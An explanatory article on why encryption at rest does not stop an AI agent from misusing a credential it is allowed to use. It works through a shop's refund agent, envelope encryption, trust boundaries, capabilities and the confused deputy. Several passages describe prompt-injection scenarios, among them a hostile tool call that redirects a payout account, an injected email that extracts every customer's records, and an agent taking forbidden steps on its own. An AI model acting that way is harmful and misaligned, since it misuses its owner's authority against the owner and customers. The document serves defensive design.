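# How an AI agent can misuse a credential it is allowed to use, even when the credential is encrypted at rest

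## The agent, its credential and the trust boundary

Encryption at rest limits who can read a stored credential, but the harm comes from what a person or program does with it after it has been decrypted.

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, run cloud servers and move money, and most of that work goes through another company's service, such as a payment processor, cloud provider or email host. The service requires proof that a request comes from an account holder. That proof is a credential, a secret value such as an API key (a long random string that the service issues to a customer's software), a token or a private key. Anyone who copies the secret can misuse it, so careful owners store it encrypted, and the program decrypts it when it needs to use it. Encryption at rest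 helps protect the credential from a thief who copies the disk, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a credential that the owner has allowed it to use.

### A shop's refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle customer support by looking up orders and issuing refunds. To issue a refund, the agent needs the shop's key for a payment service, and the shop stores that key encrypted. Anyone who has the decrypted key can refund any order, in any amount, to any account. They can also change the shop's payout account, the bank account where the payment service sends the shop's takings.

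The shop's own rule is much tighter. The agent may make one refund per order, of at most $100, to the original payment card, and only for the customer in the conversation. The shop has put this rule in the model's instructions but has not configured it in the payment service.

Researchers use very similar set-ups. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) built a mock merchant whose agent had one tool to issue refunds and another to update the payout account.

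### How a request reaches the payment service

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle, order 1042, arrived broken. What follows is a loop:

1. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness or the runtime, assembles the text that the model will read: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions.
2. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with stated arguments. Here the function is "issue refund", and the arguments are order 1042, $40 and the original card.
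3. The harness runs the function. The function's code fetches the key, decrypts it and attaches it to a request to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks the key and, if the key is valid, pays the refund.
5. The harness adds the service's reply to the text, and the model reads again and proposes the next step.

The model only produces text, and the harness performs the actions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes this process for coding agents and concludes that this makes the harness the natural place for controls. The harness may validate, modify, block or execute a proposed call, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose data through tool calls. Whoever builds the harness decides whether it does more than execute calls.

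A common minimum is to check that the named tool exists and that the arguments have the right shape. This catches a refund amount written as a word but, as Mellafe Zuvic points out, cannot determine whether a well-formed account number belongs to the right person.

### What the credential proves

The shop's key is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the internet standard for bearer tokens in OAuth, a widely used system through which an account holder lets a program act for them. It defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can, without having to prove anything else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts ordinary API keys in the same class and explains that the service therefore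 cannot distinguish an agent working as intended from the same agent after an attacker has taken control of it.

The standard gives a service three error codes for rejecting a request: one for a malformed request, one for an invalid token, such as an expired one, and one for a token whose scope does not cover the request. A token's scope is the set of operations and resources for which the service accepts it. No code covers a valid request that the account holder would not have wanted, and the service has no information with which to identify such a request.

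Jones and Hardt advise owners to prevent misuse by protecting tokens from disclosure in storage and in transport. This is sensible for a conventional program, because a developer has already decided which requests the program will send and the main worry is that somebody else gets the token. An agent chooses its requests while it runs, so it can misuse a token it rightfully holds, and keeping the token secret does not prevent that.

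In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the party that holds the authority and answers for its use. When the payment service accepts the key, it authenticates the shop. It also authorizes the refund, but only in the sense that the key covers refunds in general. Nobody has yet decided whether this agent should pay this customer $40 on order 1042. The model proposed the payment, but Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision and never as the decision itself.

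The 1975 paper also lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which matter most for securing agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder defend it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves an investigator fewer programs to examine afterwards. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. This is demanding in practice. The system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its builders should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

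The shop breaks both principles. Its key can do far more than refund $100 to a card, and the only decision anyone made about the agent's authority was to connect the agent to the key on the day of installation. Every refund since has relied on that decision.

It is also easy to fall just short of complete mediation, and checking one path to data does little to protect it if the agent can reach it by another. Bouras and colleagues limit which files an agent may open with its file-reading tool, but acknowledge that ordinary search commands, which their system also permits, may access files outside the limit. They say that their design does not provide confidentiality and that anyone who needs it must add a sandbox.

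A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, matters when the shop writes its rule down for a program. The system should deny access unless a stated condition allows it. If the shop instead lists what it forbids, it might remember to ban refunds over $100 but forget about the payout account, and the system would allow the case it forgot.

### Where to draw the trust boundary

A trust boundary separates the components that people rely on to work correctly without checking them from all other components. Components outside the boundary can make requests, and a component inside must decide how to handle each one.

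In many deployments, nobody chose where to put the trust boundary. The agent runs under the operating-system account that holds the credential, and the operating system lets the agent do whatever that account may do. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI act by default with the full authority of the user who starts them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists the credentials this typically includes on a developer's machine: a key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for publishing packages.

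The tools that people plug into agents follow the same pattern. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server on a user's own machine "runs with your user account permissions", according to the documentation quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, concludes that a compromised agent can therefore reach any credential that the user can.

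The credential is often stored unencrypted. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many frameworks steer developers towards keeping API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis covered published code, so its figures are at best a rough guide to what companies run.

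Most of this evidence concerns coding agents on developers' machines. A shop would more likely run its agent on a server, with better key storage. But the harness may still be able to decrypt the key and carry out what the model proposes. In that case, encryption protects the key from others but doesn't stop the agent from misusing it.

Several recent security papers draw the line elsewhere, between the model and the program around it. Mellafe Zuvic places the runtime and the tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, as an "untrusted parser and planner" of text that an attacker may have written. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, trust the platform that identifies the agent, the proxy that its calls pass through, the connector that translates those calls into terms a policy can refer to, the service that executes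 them and the person who writes the policy. They do not trust the model, the arguments it writes, the text that tools return or the prompt. They exclude the prompt, although the owner wrote it, because a prompt relies on the model to police itself while it is reading material that may be hostile.

Bouras and colleagues do count the developer's system prompt as trusted, but they end up in the same place. The model reads trusted and untrusted text together, so they treat whatever it proposes as an untrusted request. Ganesan goes further and distrusts the whole process that the model drives, including every program it starts. A separate program, with separate privileges, holds the keys. (This is a design on paper; Ganesan has not built a full implementation.)

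*SoK* (2026), a review of how attackers can reach agents, seems to disagree. It includes the model's weights, the system prompt and the storage for secrets in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security. Yet it also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything runs. These positions are compatible. An attacker who altered the weights could do serious damage, so the owner has to protect them, but unaltered weights still produce bad output when the model reads bad text. Mellafe Zuvic would reply that the distinction hardly matters for actions that pass through an outside check, because the check treats a tool call from a tampered model the same as one from an unaltered model that an attacker has misled.

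Each of these lines is a decision about what to check, so no experiment can show that one is correct, but we can compare their consequences. If the model is inside the boundary with the key, the shop's only protection is that the model behaves well every time, even when a customer's message contains text crafted to redirect it (prompt injection). Mellafe Zuvic simulated a misbehaving model by passing a prepared hostile tool call to LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, with no extra controls. The call was to switch the mock merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain carried it out. Because the call was fixed in advance, the test doesn't measure how often a real model would produce one, but it does show that the framework's default path had nothing to stop it.

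If the model is outside the trust boundary, every tool call is a request that something else must approve. The shop no longer has to work out why the model asked for something bad. Millstone and colleagues' guarantees do not depend on distinguishing between an attack, a model failure and an agent that strayed while pursuing an ordinary task. However, somebody has to write the shop's rule in a form that a program can evaluate, keep it where the model cannot change it, and make sure that no call bypasses the check. The protection also covers only the exchanges that pass through the check, which do not include what the agent writes to the customer in its final answer.

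### Permitted access, intended access and intended use

"The agent has access to the payment account" can mean three different things, and much of the confusion about agent security comes from mixing them up. The access the system permits is everything the payment service will do for anyone who holds the key. The access the owner intended is the part of this that the shop meant to grant, as described in its refund rule. The use the owner intended is narrower still, because it depends on the reason for the refund as well as its amount and destination.

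Millstone and colleagues illustrate the gap between permitted and intended access with an agent whose job is to summarise the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The service treats a read of any of these projects as valid, and only the organization knows which reads fall outside the agent's job. Even without an attacker, a cooperative agent can read the wrong project because the credential allows it. The scopes that services offer are often too coarse to prevent this. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope for sending email, which doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

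For the shop, the three meanings come apart as follows. In every row the agent presents the same valid key.

| Request | Payment service | Shop's rule | Did the shop want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 on order 1042 to the original card, after the customer reports a broken kettle | Accepts | Allows | Yes |
| The same refund, when the customer only asked about the warranty | Accepts | Allows | No |
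| A second $40 refund on order 1042 | Accepts | Forbids | No |
| Refund $400 on another order | Accepts | Forbids | No |
| Refund $40 to an account other than the original card | Accepts | Forbids | No |
| Change the payout account | Accepts | Forbids | No |

The service's column never changes, and encrypting the stored key would not change it either.

Industry guidance draws a related distinction. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes one entry as covering agents that misuse legitimate tools through ambiguous prompts, excess privilege or poisoned inputs, and another as covering agents that reuse, escalate or leak the credentials they inherit. The shop's agent can commit the first fault without the second, losing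 the shop's money even though the key never leaves the shop's systems.

A program can compare an amount with $100, match a card against the order record and count earlier refunds. The warranty question in the table is much harder to check, because the program would have to establish that the customer wanted a refund. The evidence for that is in the conversation, and the shop brought in a language model to read conversations.

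## What encryption at rest stops and what it does not

Suppose the shop keeps its payment key in AWS Secrets Manager, an Amazon cloud service that stores credentials for other programs. AWS documents what happens to a secret at each step, so we can find exactly where encryption stops protecting it.

### Locking and unlocking the payment key

Secrets Manager uses envelope encryption. It encrypts the credential, which is the payment key *s*, with a data key *d*, and then encrypts *d* with a master key *k*. The master key stays inside a separate key service, AWS KMS. The store holds only Encrypt(*d*, *s*) and Encrypt(*k*, *d*), where Encrypt(key, value) means the value encrypted under the key.

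When the shop first saves its payment key:

1. Secrets Manager asks the key service for a data key. The key service returns a new 256-bit key in two forms, one in plaintext (readable) and one encrypted under the master key.
2. Secrets Manager encrypts the payment key with the plaintext data key, then removes that data key from memory as soon as it can.
3. It stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted payment key.

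When the customer with the broken kettle needs a refund:

4. The refund function asks Secrets Manager for the payment key. AWS checks that the function's account has permission to read this secret and to use the master key.
5. Secrets Manager sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it and returns it in plaintext.
6. Secrets Manager decrypts the payment key with the data key and returns the payment key to the refund function.
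7. The function attaches the payment key to the refund request.

Encryption at rest stops protecting the payment key at step 6. From then on, the key is an ordinary string in the memory of the program around the model, and it works just as it would if the function had read it from an unencrypted file.

Using two keys means that the master key can stay inside the key service. AWS says that its master keys never leave the service's tamper-resistant hardware unencrypted. It also says that you can encrypt keys under other keys, but one key must eventually remain in plaintext so that the others can be decrypted. The shop therefore still has to decide who may use the master key through the key service, and it has to give the refund function that permission.

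At step 5, the key service also checks the encryption context, a set of labels bound to the encrypted data, and decrypts only if the caller supplies the same labels again. Secrets Manager uses two labels, the secret's identifier and its version. These stop anyone from passing off one secret's data key as another's. They also appear in the log, so the shop can see that somebody read the payment key at 2:14 pm. But the request doesn't include the order number, 1042, or the refund amount, $40, so the key service would still decrypt the data key if the refund were $400.

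### Encrypting the disk, the database or the secret itself

Companies can encrypt at several levels, and the choice determines which programs receive plaintext without having to ask for it.

Disk encryption works at the lowest layer. According to the documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it prevents anyone from reading unencrypted data off stolen drives or a stolen computer. It doesn't protect against attacks while the file system is mounted (connected and in use), because the operating system then gives every program an unencrypted view of the data. A server that handles refunds all day must keep its file system mounted the whole time.

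Encryption inside the database covers more than disk encryption. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transparent Data Encryption* page describes a design that encrypts everything the database writes to permanent storage but nothing in memory. A thief who copies the database's files can't read them, but a program that sends a permitted query gets plaintext. *Crypto stasis securing data at rest*, a comparison by the security firm Security Innovation, says that disk encryption can leave backups readable, while database encryption protects them but often still exposes the data to attackers who can issue queries. Some databases can also encrypt single columns with a key that the client supplies. Even then, according to PostgreSQL, someone with complete access to the server has a brief chance to intercept both the data and the key.

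OWASP's *Top 10 2010 A7 Insecure Cryptographic Storage* (2010) describes this weakness in a database that encrypts credit card numbers and automatically decrypts them for queries. An attacker who enters a database command in a web form (SQL injection) gets all the card numbers in plaintext. Montana State University's *Insecure Cryptographic Storage* repeats the example and recommends letting only the back-end applications decrypt the numbers, not the public-facing website. That works because the website doesn't need the numbers. The refund agent also reads messages from the public, but it needs the payment key to do its job.

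With application-level encryption, a program encrypts the secret before sending it to the database, so the database never has the plaintext. Securosis, an analyst firm, argues that data is generally more secure the further up the stack a company encrypts it, because the application can identify the user and what they're doing. However, somebody has to change the application's code to do this. Managed secret stores such as Secrets Manager do this work for their customers.

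Vault, a popular secret store made by HashiCorp, encrypts everything before sending it to storage, which it treats as untrusted. HashiCorp's *Security model* lists Vault's security goals and excludes protection from anyone who can inspect the memory of a running Vault or run code on its host. If an attacker compromises a client and gets its Vault credentials, the attacker can do whatever that client could do. Vault checks each client's request against a policy and refuses by default, but the policy covers which secrets the client may read, and the shop must allow the refund function to read the payment key.

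EdgeX Foundry's *Threat Model*, written for software that runs on industrial devices, makes a similar choice. It considers an attacker who clones the disk but assumes there are no unauthorised privileged administrators, because such a person could bypass every access control. In both cases the designers protect the stored copy and trust the programs and people with legitimate access.

### Who gets the key and who doesn't

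For the shop's payment key in Secrets Manager, the results are as follows.

| Who wants the payment key | Does encryption at rest stop them? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the disk | Yes | The disk holds only the encrypted payment key and the encrypted data key |
| A reader of a leaked backup or database dump | Yes | The copy holds the same two encrypted values |
| A storage administrator without decryption rights | Yes | The administrator can copy or delete the values but can't have the data key decrypted |
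| Another customer of the same cloud | Yes, unless the shop permits it | The key service refuses other accounts unless the master key's policy lets them in |
| A program with decryption rights | No | Secrets Manager returns the payment key in plaintext |
| The refund agent | No | The refund function decrypts and uses the key when the model proposes a refund |

If the shop used only disk encryption, the answers for the backup reader and the storage administrator would usually change to "no", because both work with files the running system has already decrypted. The answers for the program and the agent stay the same at every level.

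The row about other cloud customers depends on how the master key is configured. If AWS manages the key for the shop, the standard policy allows requests only from the shop's own account. According to AWS's *Decrypt* page, a shop that manages the key itself can write a policy that lets other accounts use it, and a careless policy could let in the wrong one.

An attacker can also move from the top of the table to the bottom, as one did in an incident that the web hosting company Vercel (2026) disclosed in April 2026. The attacker compromised Context.ai, a third-party AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and through it took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there the attacker worked through Vercel's systems to "enumerate and decrypt" customers' environment variables, which often hold API keys. Vercel's chief executive said the company stores all of these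 variables "fully encrypted at rest", according to SANS, a security training organisation, but Trend Micro, a security company, says the variables the attacker read were not encrypted at rest.

Vercel's account seems more likely, since Vercel runs the system and its bulletin describes the exposed values as ones that "decrypt to plaintext". But Vercel has a reason to describe its storage favorably, and no outside investigator has publicly settled the question. The answer made little difference to customers, who had to replace their keys either way because the attacker reached the variables from inside Vercel's systems. Vercel does not list as exposed the values that customers had marked "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back later.

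### The argument, stated exactly

Let Act(*s*) be the set of calls that a service accepts with credential *s*. For the shop's payment key, Act(*s*) includes both refunding the $40 kettle and changing the payout account.

1. The service accepts every call in Act(*s*) from whoever presents *s*.
2. The agent can decrypt *s*, or can have another program attach *s* to any call the agent chooses.

The agent can therefore make every call in Act(*s*), regardless of how the shop stored *s*. Encryption can greatly reduce the number of people and programs able to obtain *s*. But the payment service's rules determine Act(*s*), and those rules don't depend on whether the shop encrypted its copy. Even if the shop doubled the length of the master key, the agent could still refund $400.

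The argument covers what an agent can do, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent will misuse a credential. It also fails if any premise is false, and there are several ways to make the second premise false.

The simplest safeguard is to limit the agent's tools. If the shop's agent can act only through the refund function, and that function cannot change the payout account, the agent can't change it either, even though the key permits it. The agent can still issue any refund the function allows. The function's code enforces this limit, which holds only while the agent has no other way to get the key. An agent that can also run commands on the same server might request the payment key directly from Secrets Manager, using the same permissions as the refund function.

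The shop could also deny the agent decryption. The argument would then fail, but the agent could not issue refunds unless another program used the key on its behalf. Several designs work this way. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) calls encryption at rest a baseline and locates the greatest vulnerability at the time of use, because an agent that holds a bearer credential can both use it and reveal it. In its design, a separate program keeps the credential and performs a restricted set of actions for the agent. Infisical, a company that sells secret storage, describes a similar program in *How Agent Vault Works*. An agent that never holds the key can't leak it. But if the separate program attaches the key to whatever the agent sends, the second premise is still true and the agent can make the same calls as before.

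Finally, decryption could depend on the request. For example, a key service might release the payment key only to a program that states an order number and an amount of at most $100. The refund function could state order 1042 and $40, receive the key, and then send a request for $400. The payment service would accept it because nothing in the decrypted key records the stated order or amount. To close this gap, the program that checks the request must also send it, and the key must never reach the agent's side. The shop is then authorising each action, with decryption as one step in the process, and most of the security comes from the check.

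### Tying decryption to a person or a context

The best case against the argument comes from companies that encrypt the data an agent reads and control decryption according to who is asking. In *Whose query is this?*, Brewer makes this case on behalf of CipherStash, which sells such a product.

Brewer gives an example similar to the refund agent. A customer emails a shop to ask whether an order has shipped, and a support agent looks it up in the customer table. The database checks only the agent's service account, which has permission to read every customer's row. So if the email also includes an instruction to reply with every customer's address and latest order, and the agent follows it, the database returns them all. In Brewer's view, the injected text gained no new privileges, because the service account already had far too many.

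In CipherStash's design, each value in the table has its own encryption key, which a program can derive only by proving a particular identity. The database stores encrypted values and has no keys. The injected query still runs and returns rows, but the agent can decrypt only the fields that its proven identity covers. It can pass the other values, still encrypted, to a customer. The customer can decrypt them in their own session under their own identity, but an attacker who receives the same values can't.

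This does limit what an authorised agent can read. One successful attack through customer A's ticket could otherwise expose every customer's records, but here the attacker gets only A's. The cryptography enforces that limit even if the model does everything the attacker asks. The mechanism is sound in principle, but Brewer offers no measurements, so we have only the vendor's claim about how well the product works in practice.

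How well encryption at rest limits an agent depends heavily on whose identity the agent proves. If the agent answers each ticket under the customer's identity, it can decrypt only that customer's data. If it proves its own identity, and the shop has granted that identity access to every row because the agent serves every customer, it can decrypt all of the customers' data. The design therefore needs a trustworthy way to carry the customer's identity from the login page through the agent to the point of decryption. HashiCorp calls the lack of one a critical gap in current deployments and recommends passing on the user's identity by exchanging OAuth tokens, so that Vault can issue credentials on behalf of a known user.

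Brewer concedes that an agent working for customer A can still leak A's own data to whoever steered it. The encryption limits whose data the agent can open, but it doesn't control what the agent does afterwards, whether it summarises an order for the customer or emails it to a stranger.

Binding decryption to identity helps even less with the payment key, because customer records can be separated by customer, while the shop has a single payment key for all of them. The shop could release the key only while a verified customer is in the conversation, which would stop an agent from issuing refunds when no customer is there. But once customer A logs in, the agent can also use the key to refund customer B's order. Binding decryption to identity works best where each user has a separate credential, such as a personal GitHub token, and the service that accepts it already limits it to that user's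 account.

A shop can also write a policy that lets the key service decrypt only for a stated encryption context, such as one named secret. Another option on AWS is to tie decryption to an attested environment, an isolated machine that proves which software it is running. The key service then encrypts the data it returns for that environment, so a program that intercepts it elsewhere on the network can't read it. This would protect the payment key from an intruder running different software. But the shop's genuine refund software would pass the check even if the model inside it had just read a malicious email.

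### Protecting the credentials that nobody is using

Encryption at rest is still necessary. Companies lose disks, misplace backups and give contractors access to storage, and any of these would expose an unencrypted payment key. HashiCorp says in *When levee breaks protecting vault against advanced adversaries internal threats* that it knows of cases in which intruders copied Vault's stored data and failed to break the encryption. It gives no details that an outsider could check, but the claim is plausible because Vault is designed for this situation.

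Encryption also matters more when a company moves credentials away from its agents, because the credentials usually end up together in one place. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposal submitted to the body that writes internet standards, cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. Attackers put a credential stealer into LiteLLM's published packages, and it collected keys, passwords and configuration files from any machine that ran them. Hartman cites an estimate of more than 300 GB of compressed credentials from about 500,000 corporate identities. Disk encryption would not have prevented this, because the stealer read data that the operating system had already decrypted.

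*Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* (Posta, 2026), published in August 2026, is the vendor's own account of the design of agentgateway, a proxy that sits between agents and the services they call. The agent holds no credentials, and the proxy attaches the right one to each outgoing request. But services such as GitHub and Slack issue a separate token for each user who consents, so the company built a database to keep every user's tokens between requests. Posta admits that this database is a very attractive target.

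The question for the design is how much of that database an attacker can read after taking over the program that runs it, which Posta calls the controller. Posta says that "we encrypt at rest" does not answer it, because the controller must be able to decrypt tokens to do its work. All three versions of the design use envelope encryption, with a new data key each time the controller writes a token, but they differ in who controls the master key.

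| Master key | A thief with a copy of the database reads | An attacker inside the controller reads |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the same cluster of machines as the controller | Nothing | Every token, offline, with no log and no way to revoke access |
| Held in a key service that the controller may call at any time | Nothing | Every token while the attack lasts, but the key service logs each decryption and the owner can cut off access |
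| Held in a key service that the controller may call only with a separate grant for each request | Nothing | Only tokens for which a live user request has produced a grant |

Posta says that nobody should use in production the version that keeps the key in the cluster, and considers the second version reasonable for owners who can accept detecting a theft and stopping it partway. The third version uses context-bound decryption. When the controller encrypts a user's data key, it attaches a label computed from that user's identity. To decrypt the key later, the controller must ask a separate approving program, which verifies the user's login token again, checks the proxy's single-use proof, which expires after about 30 seconds, and computes the label itself. The program then issues a short-lived grant that works only for data with that label, so a grant for Alice can't be used to decrypt Bob's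 token.

An ordinary policy in the key service can't require the token's owner to be the person making the current request, because the key service receives only the controller's identity, never the user's. The approving program supplies that missing information, and it has no database and can't decrypt anything. So an attacker who takes over only the controller can't steal all the stored tokens. If the attacker also takes over the approving program, the protection is no stronger than in the second version. The extra program also adds delay and is one more component to secure.

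Even with grants, an attacker who stays inside the controller could copy each token as a request brings it into memory, so the tokens of busy users would leak first. The design is also not meant to hide a token from the proxy that is using it. When Alice's agent asks to delete a GitHub repository, the proxy receives her token in plaintext, while Bob's stays encrypted. The proxy then attaches Alice's token to the request and sends it, unless a policy on the proxy or the approving program forbids the call.

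## How an authorised agent comes to misuse a credential

An agent misuses a credential when it sends a request that the service accepts but the owner did not want. A user may ask for something they have no right to, or an attacker may plant instructions in text the agent reads. An agent may also pass its full authority to a second agent that needs only a little of it, or decide on its own that a forbidden step would help it finish its job.

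Conventional programs had a version of this problem decades before language models. In the best-known case, every program ran as written and nobody stole a password.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

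Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To let it write there, Tymshare gave the compiler a permission called the "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory.

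The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer came to know the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Then:

1. The compiler passed the name BILL to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
2. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so it opened the file.
3. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

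Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when programmers wrote the output code, and some people were entitled to put files in it. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another.

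The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, although nobody had changed the code. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every place in the compiler that wrote a file.

The shop could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose the agent fills in a refund form with whatever account number the customer gives, and a member of staff reviews each form before paying. Later, somebody connects the payment key so that small refunds go out automatically. The code that fills in the form hasn't changed, but customers can now have small refunds sent to any account they choose without staff review.

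### Ambient authority

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer's authority covered the customer's own files, and the license covered everything in SYSX. The compiler should have used the license for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler's programmers had no way to specify which authority to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy because it acts for someone else and mixes up that person's authority with its own.

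*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. File permissions in Unix, a family of operating systems, are an example. A program presents no credential when it asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

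The shop's payment key is in effect ambient, even though the payment service requires somebody to present it, because the refund function attaches the same key to every call and the model never chooses among several. A refund on order 1042 produces the same request whether the person who bought the kettle or a stranger asked for it. The request shows which order to refund but not who asked, just as the compiler's request showed the file but not the customer.

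Tymshare tried to fix this by adding a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it wanted to use. If the compiler asked to open BILL under the customer's authority, the operating system would now refuse. This worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two authorities, and the call did not cover kinds of authority other than access to files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

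### Passing the name and the right together

Hardy's answer is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. Customers with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, so they could not direct the compiler there. The compiler would not need to check anything, because the customer would supply both the destination and the right to use it.

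For the refund agent, the shop could issue a refund token when it ships an order. The token for order 1042 would allow one refund of up to $40 to the original card, and only the buyer's logged-in session could pass it to the agent. A customer who asked for a refund on a stranger's order would have no token to pass. The payment service's ordinary key isn't limited in this way, so the shop would have to build the tokens itself and keep the key out of the agent's reach.

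Miller and colleagues reply to three main objections to capabilities. One is that capabilities are only another way of writing down access control lists, the lists kept with each resource of who may use it. If you put all of a system's permissions in a table with users down the side and resources along the top, an access control list is a column and a set of capabilities is a row, so they appear to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how a program names the resource it wants. With access control lists, the name and the right come from different places, and the system combines them later. The compiler went wrong when a name from the customer was combined with a right from Tymshare.

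In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach. If Alice's program has no way to contact Bob's, it can't give Bob's program anything. This rule addresses another objection to capabilities, that rights will spread out of control because anyone who holds a capability can give it to anyone else.

The remaining objection is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues accept this but show how to make a capability stop working. Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarding program, which passes his messages on to the real resource. When Alice tells the program to stop, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer does anything for him or for anyone he gave it to.

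These replies do not apply to API keys. Miller and colleagues concede that the objections about spreading and revocation hold for capabilities that work like ordinary keys, which a holder can copy for anyone. An agent can paste an API key into an email, and the shop cannot cancel the key for one program without cancelling it for every program that uses it. The key also doesn't identify which order the holder has a right to refund. An API key therefore provides very little of what Hardy wanted from capabilities.

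Removing ambient authority also doesn't prevent misuse if the program is careless with the authorities it holds. Miller and colleagues describe someone who tries every key on a ring until one opens the door. Even with separate keys, this person can open a door for the wrong purpose. To avoid that, a program has to keep track of what each authority is for.

Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He gives no figures for his claim that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones, but his account of the compiler's mistake doesn't depend on that claim.

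### When the attacker supplies only the words

In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from confused-deputy attacks, and used it to find out what capabilities can prevent. Suppose an attacker wants to change a protected location *r*, such as the billing file. The program is safe if at least one of these conditions holds:

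1. Nothing the attacker does affects the value that ends up in *r*.
2. The attacker could have written that value to *r* directly.

An attacker has no influence if the first condition holds, and doesn't need a deputy if the second does. Neither condition held for the compiler, because the customer changed the contents of BILL without the right to do so. Capabilities fix this because the customer can no longer direct the compiler to BILL.

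A web server might copy text from a visitor's form into a database. The server already has the right to write to the database, and the visitor supplies only the content. This case also fails both conditions, but capabilities don't help, because the visitor never had to name the protected location. In another of the paper's examples, the attacker only sets a value to true or false, and the trusted program then writes one of two numbers to the protected location.

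The refund agent is much more like the web server than the compiler. It can already use the payment key. The model chooses an order and an amount based on the customer's account of what happened with a kettle. Refund tokens would stop a customer from choosing a stranger's order, but not from getting $40 back for a kettle that works.

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do stop every attack if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't change directly. They say this restriction would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. It would rule out the refund agent, whose job is to pay out money that customers can't take themselves.

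Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and blocks values with a low label from being written to a protected location. If the labels also record influence on the program's choices (such as the true-or-false value above), this prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language.

Even so, some outside influence is legitimate. A customer who submits a longer program to the compiler should get a larger bill, and so should be able to affect the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the designer mark code that is supposed to act on outside input, and their definition exempts the marked code. The shop would have to exempt its refund function too, because a customer's complaint is supposed to lead to a refund. The safety of the shop's money would then depend on the checks inside that function.

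Tracking is harder still with a language model, because any text it reads may affect what it proposes. A cautious tracker would have to give nearly every tool call the label of the least trusted text in the conversation.

### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published in March 2026, adapt the confused deputy to AI agents. Let *R* be the set of permissions in a system, where (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access or influence *b*. An agent that acts on a target for a user is a confused deputy when

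(user, target) ∉ *R* and (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

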